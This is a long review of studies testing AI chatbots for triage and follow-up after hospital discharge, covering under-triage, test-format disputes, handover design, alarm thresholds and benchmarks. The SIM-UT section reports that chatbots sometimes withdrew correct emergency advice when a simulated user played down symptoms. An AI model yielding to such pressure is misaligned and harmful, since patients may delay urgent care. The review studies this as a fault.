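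The team later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Pooling these with the original 64 responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The later test, on 27 January, may have used an updated model, but the comparison still shows how much the rate depends on the choice of emergencies. A reviewer made a similar point in the journal's *Peer Review File*, adding that the figure of 960 responses overstates the size of the test because most of the variations hardly changed the answers.

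The study is therefore poor evidence that the product misses half of all emergencies. It is better evidence of a weakness with patients who are not yet desperately ill but are likely to get worse, as in both scenarios. Many complications at home start this way. A heart failure patient who is slowly retaining fluid can also speak in full sentences for days.

Test results made ChatGPT Health less likely to over-triage harmless complaints but did not improve its recognition of emergencies. Without results, it over-triaged 95% of the cases that were safe to monitor at home, usually by advising a doctor's visit within weeks. With results, it over-triaged 34%, and it never sent any of these patients to the emergency room. A connected record may therefore spare patients some needless visits. In the emergencies, it under-triaged 47% of cases without results and 56% with them, a difference that could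 be due to chance. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when it had laboratory results, and some of the explanations described normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring.

The product did much better on some problems like those that arise in aftercare. Both C and D were acceptable in 12 scenarios, including a swollen calf after a long journey and light-headedness after starting a thiazide, a type of water pill. Only two of the 384 responses to these scenarios were less urgent than C, though ChatGPT Health chose C over D about 73% of the time.

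#### When family or friends play down the symptoms

Reassurance from family or friends affected the borderline vignettes, which had two acceptable answers. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without such a comment and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, a raw increase of about fourfold. A statistical model that compared variants of the same vignette gave an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

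The effect was less dangerous than one would expect from the odds ratio. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a reassuring comment stayed within the acceptable range. The comments had no significant effect in the vignettes with one correct answer. A daughter's comment that her mother is "probably just tired" might change the model's advice when the decision is close, but this study does not show that it would make the model miss a clear emergency.

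Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect either, but there were too few errors to rule out an effect. The results are compatible with an under-triage rate from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

#### Uneven crisis messages

Low mood is common after serious illness, so an aftercare system also has to respond safely to thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a crisis-line banner, but did so unpredictably. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and in none when the message also included normal test results. Across seven such scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

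The researchers say the banner was more reliable for patients at lower risk, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the banner was inconsistent. By the supplement's classification, the banner appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 24% when the patient had active thoughts but no method. All the banners in the second group came from a single scenario.

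*Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) reports a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 from Gemini and 4 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### Did the test format cause the errors?

OpenAI welcomed the research but objected to the method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the study used one message to get one recommendation. The company also said that safety improvements were still to come, Gizmodo reported. According to Digital Health Insights, the Mount Sinai researchers acknowledged that the product is designed for conversation but noted that their vignettes were clearer than most patients' messages.

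Follow-up questions can reveal a danger sign, but only if the model asks them and the patient answers well. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* compares the study with the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which models gave accurate advice on their own but were much less accurate when members of the public supplied the information.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The first version of the paper, posted in March, compared two ways of asking five models about 17 scenarios. In 1,275 constrained trials, the models had to follow exam-style rules like those in the original study, which included answering with a letter and not asking clarifying questions. In 850 naturalistic trials, they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. Accuracy on the matched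 trials rose from 63.6% to 70.1%, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

The clearest result came from an asthma case run 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but recommended it every time when answering in its own words. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times when choosing a letter and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

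This was a weak basis for dismissing the original study. Language models had written the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis case, with vomiting, rapid breathing and three days without insulin, was much more obvious than the original. The naturalistic trials changed both the background instructions and the answer format. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region.

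Their revised paper fixes some of these problems and reaches a different conclusion. They tested six models on the standard variant of all 60 original vignettes, changing the wording and the answer format separately.

| Message and answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
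| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

On the original cases, the models did slightly worse with patient-style messages and free answers than in the exam format, and the researchers now write that their results don't support the general claim that natural interaction fixes poor triage. The emergency column shows why a single under-triage rate is hard to interpret. Every free answer counted as a miss was graded C, "within 24 to 48 hours". For the cases that gave only symptoms, the models typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs were present. The scale has no category for "today", so the language models that graded these answers chose C.

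A patient told to seek care "within 48 hours" rather than "today" could spend a night at home with a worsening asthma attack, so the low score understates how good the advice was. But "today" can also be too slow, and at nine on a Saturday evening a patient may be able to follow it only by going to the emergency department. Doctors also disagree about the standard, as the clinician who audited the free answers did not agree with the original physicians that the asthma case required the emergency department.

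Together, the two papers support a narrower conclusion than either headline, which is that ChatGPT Health sometimes recognised warning signs but still chose a slower option, at least when it had to answer with a letter. How often it would do so in an ordinary conversation is unknown, because neither team let the patient reply.

### How the audience changes the answer

The framing of the prompt, like the format of the answer, can change a model's judgement. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, tested GPT-5.2 Instant on 80 invented cases in early January. Twenty-four contained red flags, such as signs of an infected joint or a loss of blood supply to the arm. The researchers submitted each case three times, telling the model once that it was answering a patient, once a general physician and once an orthopaedic surgeon.

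The model made a safety-critical under-triage error in 10 of the 24 red-flag cases when answering the patient, 6 when answering the general physician and 3 when answering the surgeon. The case descriptions were identical and included examination findings that few patients could supply, so the difference came from the instructions about the audience, not from unclear wording by patients.

A calm, friendly tone may explain part of it. The two surgeons who graded the answers counted reassurance that was likely to delay care as an error, even if the answer used the word "urgent" elsewhere. That seems right, since a worried patient may well remember the reassurance. But the numbers are small. Chance could easily explain the gap between the patient and general physician versions, and the gap between the patient and surgeon versions was only just statistically significant. The researchers also ran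 each prompt only once and did not let the model ask questions.

The researchers then compared 20 pairs of cases that differed in one detail, such as a fever, a history of cancer or the use of blood thinners. In six pairs the model did not change its advice as it should have, most often because it failed to raise the urgency when they added a red flag. A similar failure after a knee operation would be giving the same advice about a sore calf whether or not the patient had become short of breath.

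Developers could have the model judge urgency in clinical terms before it writes the message for the patient. None of these studies tested that design, and the model could soften the warning again when rewriting it for the patient. Some evidence suggests that instructions can help. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest score in their paper, though this came from a single run.

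Asking the model how sure it is seems less promising. In Ramaswamy's study, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers to the same vignette were right.

### Newer models

Later tests suggest that newer models miss fewer emergencies, though they still miss some. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots in July on 150 questions about breathing and lung disease, 50 of which described emergencies. The chatbots answered in their own words, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

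ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the emergencies, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The test included only 50 emergencies, so ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The physicians had agreed on a range of acceptable advice for each question, which makes a rigid scale a less likely explanation for these errors. The models also sometimes gave different advice when asked the same question twice. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of the questions, and Grok 4.1's for 85%.

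A test closer to aftercare used 20 invented phone calls from women having treatment for gynaecological cancers. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, all recognised every call that belonged in the most urgent category. ChatGPT rated one call as less urgent than it was and three as more urgent. These results are good, but 20 calls are too few to reveal an uncommon error.

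*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models information from 123 cases in stages, as a patient might. Each of the 269 messages included everything the patient had disclosed so far. When the models should have asked for more information before recommending care, they did so only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent doctor's visit instead.

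One of their examples, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", is nearly the same as the heart failure patient's message on day six. ChatGPT-5.5 first advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and asked its questions at the end. Each part is sensible, but a dizzy patient has to read all of it to work out what to do. A shorter answer could tell her to sit down, ask whether she has fainted or has chest pain, trouble speaking or weakness on one side, and tell her to call an ambulance if any of these apply.

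The benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped to build the cases and also classified the answers. A medical trainee, not a senior doctor, reviewed the cases that needed clinical judgement. A cap on answer length may also have cut off advice in about 14% of the answers given without the extra instruction.

### Missed emergencies and needless visits

A system could avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to hospital, but it would raise many false alarms. Hua and colleagues measured both missed urgent cases and false alarms. The table shows results for six of their models without the extra instruction. "Urgent" here includes same-day care, so the missing category that complicated the ChatGPT Health results does not explain these misses.

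| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

The models that missed fewer urgent cases generally raised more false alarms. HuatuoGPT-o1, which its developers trained for medicine, missed the most, so medical training alone does not guarantee safe triage. Only 51 of the messages were urgent, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

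A better system can reduce both missed urgent cases and false alarms, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5's missed urgent cases fell to 9.8% and its false alarms to 16.5%. But the same instruction raised Gemini Flash Lite's missed urgent cases from 5.9% to 19.6%. A hospital that changes its prompt or model therefore needs to measure both error rates again.

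Missing an emergency is usually worse than causing a needless visit. But besides the risk of an unnecessary admission, a false alarm can make a patient less likely to go the next time the system tells her to. A rule similar to the one for missing facts applies here. Suppose *p* is now the chance that she has the complication, *M* is the harm of missing it and *V* is the burden of a needless visit. Sending her in is the better choice if

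*p* > *V* / (*V* + *M*)

For illustration, if missing a clot would be 99 times as bad as a needless visit, a visit is justified when the chance of a clot is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. This is why a doctor may want a scan for a calf that is probably just sore.

The type of operation mainly changes *p*. New calf pain is more suspicious in the weeks after a hip replacement than after cataract surgery, where sudden loss of vision would be the greater worry. Worsening stomach pain and fever five days after bowel surgery could mean that the join in the bowel is leaking, so the system should treat them more urgently than the same symptoms after a wrist operation.

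The patient's circumstances can change all three quantities. A minor bump on the head is more dangerous for someone on blood thinners. A fever during chemotherapy may need emergency treatment even if the patient feels fairly well. Someone who lives alone may have nobody to notice that she has become confused, and a night in a crowded emergency department may itself harm someone who is very frail.

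Living far from a hospital makes a needless visit more of a burden, but it also makes getting worse at home more dangerous. Digital Health Insights cites an OpenAI figure of more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. In the clot example, if the longer journey raises *V* from 1 to 4, the threshold rises to about 4%. If the added danger raises *M* fourfold too, the threshold returns to 1%. The patient may need to act earlier than someone who lives beside the hospital, for example by calling about her calf at noon, while the clinic can still arrange a scan that day.

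## How should a system hand a patient over to a clinician?

For an escalation to work, the system must recognise that a patient needs help, and someone must receive the message, understand it and reach the patient in time. The hospital has to provide staff for this, including at weekends, because a better language model cannot fill a gap in staffing.

### Where to send the patient

The right person to contact depends on the problem. The times below are examples that a hospital would adapt to its own services.

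| Route | Examples | Who acts | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Breathlessness at rest, chest pain, fainting | The patient, or someone with her, calls an ambulance | Immediately |
| Same-day call | Three pounds gained since yesterday, a newly swollen calf | The nurse on duty, or the on-call clinician at weekends | Within a few hours |
| Next-day message | No date yet for a blood test | Clinic staff | By the end of the next working day |
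| Pharmacist query | Amlodipine on one medicine list but not on another | A pharmacist | Before the next dose is due |

In an emergency, the system should tell the patient to call an ambulance before it alerts the hospital. If it messages a nurse first and waits for a reply, the delay could kill the patient.

Most handovers are much less urgent. *Utility and Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Patient‐Initiated Contact After Functional Rhinoplasty* reports that 137 of 378 patients called or messaged their surgeon's office after nasal surgery, 181 times in total. Only 49 of these contacts needed intervention, usually a prescription for painkillers, and staff sent nobody to the emergency department. Two patients went there without contacting the office first, one with a nosebleed and one with a fever and muscle aches. Patients recovering from heart failure are much sicker and would need more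 same-day calls, but they will also have many questions that can wait until morning.

### A handover from start to finish

*An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated follow-up is useful only when staff are available to respond. It proposes that each check-in have a target response time and a specific role responsible for acting on it, such as a nurse coordinator or pharmacist. The paper does not test this proposal in a trial. Staffing alone may not be enough, since the Pennsylvania texting trial had people ready to respond and still found no fall in hospital returns.

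For the heart failure patient who has gained three pounds by Saturday morning, a complete handover could go as follows.

1. The weight gain triggers the handover because it meets the limit in her written plan. The system immediately asks about breathlessness at rest, chest pain and fainting, since any of these would mean calling an ambulance instead.
2. It tells her what to do while she waits. She should keep to her prescribed dose, take no extra water pill, and call an ambulance if she becomes breathless at rest, has chest pain or faints. It also tells her when to expect a call and which number to ring if nobody calls.
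3. It sends a message to the heart failure nurse on duty. A shared inbox is riskier, because each person who opens it can assume that a colleague is dealing with the alert. Naming a role also works better than naming an individual, who may be on holiday.
4. The message gives the nurse what she needs to decide, including what the system does not know.
5. A time limit starts when the system sends the message, not when somebody opens it.
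6. The nurse calls the patient and records what they agreed. Only then does the system close the alert, because opening a message does not show that anyone has acted on it.
7. If the nurse does not respond in time, the system alerts the next person on the rota.

The message itself can be short:

> Please call this patient by 1 pm today. She is 78, lives alone, and is on her third day at home after a hospital stay for heart failure. Her weight is up 3 lb since yesterday, but she weighed herself after breakfast today. Her plan says to call the same day for a gain of 3 lb or more. Her furosemide was recently increased to 40 mg twice a day, and she says she took both doses yesterday. At 10:05 she reported no breathlessness at rest, chest pain or fainting. Her blood pressure and potassium since discharge are not known. She has been told not to take an extra pill and to call an ambulance if she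 is breathless at rest.

The system should send the patient's own words with this summary, in case the model has softened them. It should also tell the clinician who was typing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study in which GPT-4 read portal messages about patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4 identified the proxy user in only 76% of the messages written by a parent or other proxy. A model could also mistake a daughter using her mother's account for the mother, so the system should ask who is typing.

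Rehman and colleagues tell hospitals to ask vendors what happens when no human responds within the target time. In this example, the system might alert the on-call clinician at 11:30 if the nurse has not accepted the message. If nobody has called the patient by 1 pm, the system should tell her that the handover has failed and give her the nurse advice line's number so that she can seek help herself.

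Sometimes the patient stops replying. If her last message mentioned chest pain, staff should phone her at once, then her emergency contact. If they can't reach anyone, they should ask the emergency services to check on her. If she has only missed a routine check-in, the system can try again at another time or on another number before adding her to a list for staff to call. The system should never record silence as "no concerns".

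The whole system can also fail. Rehman and colleagues recommend a documented "kill switch" plan that sets out who may turn the system off, what would justify this and how staff would look after patients while it is off. Hospitals need the same backup arrangements for patient care during an ordinary power cut.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

A fixed rule might tell every patient who reports being breathless at rest to call an ambulance. It gives the same result each time, and the hospital can test it fully before using it. But it covers only situations that someone foresaw. A patient might write that she slept in her armchair because lying flat felt like drowning, without mentioning breathlessness. This is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, and a language model has a good chance of recognising it.

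Model judgement is less predictable. In the triage studies, models gave different advice depending on the format of the answer or the intended reader, and sometimes when asked the same question twice.

Developers can combine the two. *A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French and colleagues, 2025) describes a texting service that 290 new mothers used in 2020, before today's language models. Software interpreted their questions, but clinicians wrote separate algorithms for dangerous symptoms. If a mother asked about swollen legs, for example, the service checked for signs of a blood clot instead of assuming the swelling was normal. The most urgent alerts reached staff by text message and others by email. Patients could also send "TEXT ME" to get a person's attention, which was a sensible precaution because the software's answers were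 only 77% accurate.

Dora, an automated phone assistant from the British company Ufonia, is moving towards a similar design. It calls patients after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks drifting across the vision). The current English version follows a rule-based conversation. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned ten-language trial in which a language model will hold the conversation. A fixed algorithm will still decide whether the patient passes, and a clinician will review the report.

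A fixed rule can act only on the answer it receives, so this design can fail when the system misunderstands or misses what a patient says. *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024), an early study of Dora, traced most disagreements between Dora and the supervising doctors to misunderstood or badly transcribed replies, such as "no, yes". In a Dutch study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), two patients reported new floaters, which can signal a detached retina. Dora did not capture their answers and asked again. Both patients then said no, and Dora recorded no floaters.

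A language model could make the same kind of mistake by summarising "I can't catch my breath" as tiredness, so the breathlessness rule would never apply. For the most serious red flags, the system should therefore ask a direct question, let the patient answer by pressing a button or key, and apply the rule to that answer without passing it through the model. It should treat an unclear answer as a yes until a person has checked. The model can still raise the urgency when it detects something the rules do not cover, but should not be able to lower it.

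A fixed rule will cause some false alarms, but they are worth accepting for a short list of symptoms where one miss could be fatal. A daughter's comment that her mother is just tired can't change the rule's result, and the rule stays the same when the vendor updates the model.

### Why only one alarm in six may be real

For less obvious problems, the hospital has to choose how readily the system raises an alarm. Suppose patients complete 10,000 check-ins, and 3% of these involve a serious problem. Suppose also that the system flags 95% of the check-ins that involve a serious problem (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

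- Of the 300 patients with a serious problem, it catches 285 and misses 15.
- Of the 9,700 others, it flags 15%, or 1,455.
- The nurses therefore receive 1,740 alarms, of which 285 are real. This is 16.4%, or about one in six.

Meinert and colleagues' cost estimate allowed ten minutes for a nurse to call each patient back. At that rate, answering 1,740 alarms would take 290 nurse hours. Phoning all 10,000 patients would take 1,667 hours, so the system still saves a lot of work. The real total would be higher, because nurses also have to read records and call again when nobody answers.

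The table compares this setting with two invented alternatives. The last column assumes that the nurses have only 240 hours (eight hours a day for 30 days) and call patients back in no particular order.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Serious problems caught | Missed | False alarms | Nurse hours needed | Serious problems reached in 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 98% | 70% | 294 | 6 | 2,910 | 534 | 132 |
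| Original | 95% | 85% | 285 | 15 | 1,455 | 290 | 236 |
| Less cautious | 85% | 95% | 255 | 45 | 485 | 123 | 255 |

With enough nurses, the more cautious setting catches nine more patients than the original but needs about 27 extra nurse hours for each. That could be worthwhile if it prevents deaths. With only 240 nurse hours, the same change is harmful because the nurses have time for only 1,440 calls. More than half of the alarms go unanswered, and the nurses reach 132 patients with serious problems instead of 236.

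Sorting the alarms by urgency would recover much of this loss if the system can tell which are most urgent. But a hospital still needs to know how many nurses will answer the alarms to choose a sensible threshold. The sensitivity a vendor reports is not enough on its own to make that choice.

### Results from systems in use

The best published evidence on automated handovers comes from three studies of Dora. The versions studied did not use a large language model to hold the conversation, and cataract patients recover more predictably than most people leaving a medical ward. The largest study, *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026), examined Dora's routine use at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in 2022 and 2023. Several of its researchers worked for Ufonia, Dora's developer, and some Ufonia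 staff also worked on the other two studies.

| Study | Completed calls compared | Standard of comparison | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinert and colleagues | 195 | An eye doctor listening to the same call | 60 | 18 | 4 |
| Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | 87 | A separate phone call from a clinician | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Higham and colleagues | 1,213 | Unexpected treatment changes in hospital records | 75 | 371 | At least 4 |

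The results depend heavily on the standard of comparison. Meinert and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, but these figures measure agreement with a doctor who heard the same answers. None of the four patients Dora missed needed further review when a clinician called them back. No patient in the study had a detached retina or a serious infection inside the eye, so the study could not show whether Dora would detect these emergencies.

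In the Dutch study, the reported sensitivity in the first week was 100%, but only one patient had a real problem, so the false alarms are more informative. Dora flagged 51 of the 87 patients, partly because it treats missing information as a potential concern. Mishearing was probably not the main cause of the false alarms, because the reported accuracy figures imply that a clinician who listened to recordings of 100 Dora calls also flagged 44 of them. Clinicians who phoned the patients themselves could ask them what they meant, and found only one concern. A language model that asks good follow-up questions might therefore raise far fewer false alarms.

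Some problems cause no symptoms. At four weeks, 98 of the Dutch patients completed another Dora call shortly before a hospital visit. The hospital visits showed that four patients whom Dora had not identified needed a change in their care. Three of the four had no symptoms, and the other had double vision that came from the eye without the new lens.

In routine NHS use, 16.8% of Dora's alarms led to an unexpected treatment change. This matches the one in six above partly by coincidence, since Dora had more false alarms than the example but its patients also had more problems, many of them mild. Of the 767 patients Dora cleared, 99.5% had no unexpected treatment change within two weeks. That is a modest improvement over clearing everyone, which would have been right about 93% of the time because about 93% of all patients who completed a call had no recorded problem. The researchers did not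 examine every cleared patient, and some may have gone to another hospital, so Dora's true sensitivity in routine use is unknown.

More serious problems may go undetected among patients who never complete a call than among those who do. Of the 1,580 eligible patients, 222 did not answer and another 145 hung up or otherwise failed to complete the call, 23% in total. At that rate, the 10,000 completed check-ins in the earlier example would be accompanied by about 3,000 unfinished ones. If 3% of those patients also had a serious problem, that would be about 90 people, six times as many as the system missed among completed calls. Higham and colleagues say in one part of their paper that staff checked the notes of patients who did not answer and discharged most of them, but in another part that clinicians contacted them. Discharge may be reasonable for cataract patients who do not answer, but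 it would be a poor default after heart failure.

Clinicians at the two trusts called flagged patients back within 48 hours, a delay that would also be too long for the heart failure patient. Whether the calls saved staff time depended on what they replaced. In Buckinghamshire, a nurse or doctor had previously phoned every patient. In Oxford, about two thirds of patients had gone home with no planned hospital follow-up, so flagging one of them created new work for staff.

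Dora has since spread, with nine UK trusts using it and more than 12,000 calls in a year, according to a BBC report cited in Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians’ time*. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, describes the results as promising but not strong enough to justify replacing ordinary follow-up visits everywhere.

Newer voice agents use language models to understand and produce speech in real time. Healthcare Dive reported in 2025 that Universal Health Services, an American hospital company, had begun using one from Hippocratic AI for calls after discharge at two subsidiaries. The two companies said that patients had responded well. In its marketing, *Built For Trust*, Hippocratic AI says that its agents can pass a patient to a nurse during the call, which would avoid the wait for a call-back if a nurse is free. It also claims more than 725,000 test calls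 and 200 million interactions with patients, but these counts do not measure how many patients needed a nurse and never got one. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether such systems identify the right patients for escalation and how much follow-up work remains for staff.

### When a clinician checks the answer first

Reply-drafting tools avoid a handover because a clinician approves every answer, but this is safe only if the clinician notices the errors.

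In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

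If one draft in 100 contained an error like these, and reviewers caught them at the same rate, about seven in every 1,000 messages would still reach patients with the error. The physicians were answering simulated messages, so they may have taken less care than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and reviewers have less reason to expect an error when errors are much rarer.

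Careful review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. Tang (2026) interviewed 16 nurses in China who used a language model for patient education, and they said it made their work more efficient but required extra oversight. A hospital that introduces drafts to save time may therefore be relying on its staff not to check them thoroughly.

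Experience only partly protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading a scan is different from editing a message, but a long run of good drafts could build trust in the same way.

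A reviewer can also undo a correct decision. One of the cataract patients asked Dora about sensitivity to light, and Dora flagged the call. A human quality checker at Ufonia then changed the result to "no concerns". The patient had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye and later went to hospital with new symptoms. Reviewers should be free to raise a case's urgency but should speak to the patient before lowering it.

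Clinicians review drafts best when they have something to compare them with and a short list of things to check, such as medicine changes, doses and red flags. Review becomes routine approval when their inboxes are full, nearly every draft is fine, and they are asked only whether the text reads well.

Hospitals can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting a known error in a few drafts, with a safeguard that stops those drafts from reaching patients, and counting how many the reviewers correct. This is a better test than the share of drafts that staff send unchanged, which could be high simply because the drafts are good. Mass General Brigham, which has piloted AI drafts, quotes the researcher Bitterman describing human review as essential but not sufficient by itself.

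Reviewing the reply also does not help a patient whose message is still waiting in the inbox. The hospital should apply its red flag rules as soon as the message arrives, before the model drafts a reply, so that a breathless patient is immediately told to call an ambulance.

### Consumer chatbots have nobody to call

A consumer chatbot can recognise a warning sign, tell the patient what to do while she waits and write a good summary for a nurse. But it has no nurse to send the summary to, no staff who must respond within a set time and usually no way to confirm that anyone has helped her. The patient has to contact a clinician and make sure she gets help herself, possibly while ill and alone.

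*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, a 2026 perspective article, argues that patients with new or worsening symptoms need a route back to a clinician accountable for assessing those symptoms, not firm reassurance from a chatbot. It also suggests that clinicians routinely ask patients, without judgement, whether they have consulted an AI system. Clinicians can then find out what those who have consulted one concluded and correct it if necessary.

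A responsible chatbot would tell the heart failure patient that nobody at the hospital has seen the conversation. It would tell her to call the number on her discharge papers now, give her three or four sentences to read out, and explain whom to call next if nobody answers. This works only if the papers list a number that is staffed on Saturdays.

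## How should these systems be tested before and after patients use them?

Even if an assistant answered hundreds of test questions well, a hospital would not know whether the heart failure patient could use it safely. She might leave out her weight gain, misread the answer, or wait for a call-back that nobody has time to make. No single test covers all of these failures, so the table lists the main tests in a sensible order, starting with those that are cheap and put no patient at risk.

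| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Common errors and bad advice that recurs | Whether patients will supply the facts that the questions contained |
| Simulated conversations | Many faults that appear over several messages, such as skipped topics | How real patients talk, misunderstand and act |
| Tests with real people | Advice that ordinary users often cannot obtain or follow | How people behave when they are ill and at home |
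| Silent running beside usual care | Broken links to records, more alarms than staff can answer | The effect of the advice, because patients never see it |
| Randomised trial | Benefits and harms too large for the trial to miss | Rare harms, and the effects of later versions |
| Monitoring in use | A sudden or large decline in performance | What would have happened without the system |

### Fixed questions

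A fixed set of questions is the quickest way to find recurring faults, such as the bad advice on getting out of bed after a hip fracture. A hospital can write the questions from its own past calls and keep them private so no developer can train a model on them. Some should come in pairs that differ in one important detail, as in the test on shoulder and elbow problems.

Most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so the marking scheme has to list what a good answer must include. The dispute over ChatGPT Health's triage is a reason to test answers in the form patients will see.

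### Simulated conversations

Some faults appear only after several messages. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, Kenya and South Africa use on WhatsApp. A language model played the users, imitating their languages, habits and money worries, for more than 5,000 turns of conversation. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but sometimes withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed that a mother could wait until morning, although her child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis.

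A test with a fixed question would have counted the first answer as a pass. Two of the researchers, including the first author, work for UserTrace, the company behind the test method, so they have an interest in finding faults that other tests miss. Their examples show that the fault exists, but not how common it is.

Two benchmarks test discharge teaching itself. The earlier one, DischargeSim (Yao and colleagues), had each of 18 models teach simulated patients from 49 discharge notes, then gave the patients a multiple-choice exam. Patients taught by GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 84.9%. Those taught by the smallest model, which communicated very badly, still scored 52.9%, so patients could probably answer many of the questions by guessing or from general knowledge.

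#### How DischargeBench works

DischargeBench, from Jang and colleagues, is larger and harder to pass by guessing. It has 320 cases, 20 from each of 16 groups of conditions, all based on real discharge notes. The model being tested acts as the educator and receives the discharge note, a description of the patient and a list of topics to cover. Llama 3.3 plays a patient with low or high health literacy and one of five personalities: neutral, conscientious, anxious, distrustful, or inclined to play down symptoms. Another model keeps the patient in character and decides when the session ends. Eight educator models each completed every case five times, producing 12,800 conversations.

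An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, then scores each conversation in four ways.

- **Conversation quality** covers naturalness, responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance, each from 1 to 5. Software separately calculates the reading grade.
- **Topic coverage** is the number of checklist points the educator earns, divided by the number available for that patient. Naming a new medicine earns one point. The dose, the route, the frequency and the precautions earn half a point each. An educator that names a new tablet and its dose and tells the patient to swallow it, but not how often, earns two of the three points.
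- **Simulated comprehension** comes from six open questions that the simulated patient answers after the conversation. A correct answer scores 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The researchers first remove the medical details from the patient's script, so that it has to rely on what the educator said.
- **Claim safety** splits the educator's speech into single claims. The judge checks whether each claim agrees with the note and whether it could harm this patient.

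| Educator | Topic coverage | Simulated comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.66 | 0.59 |
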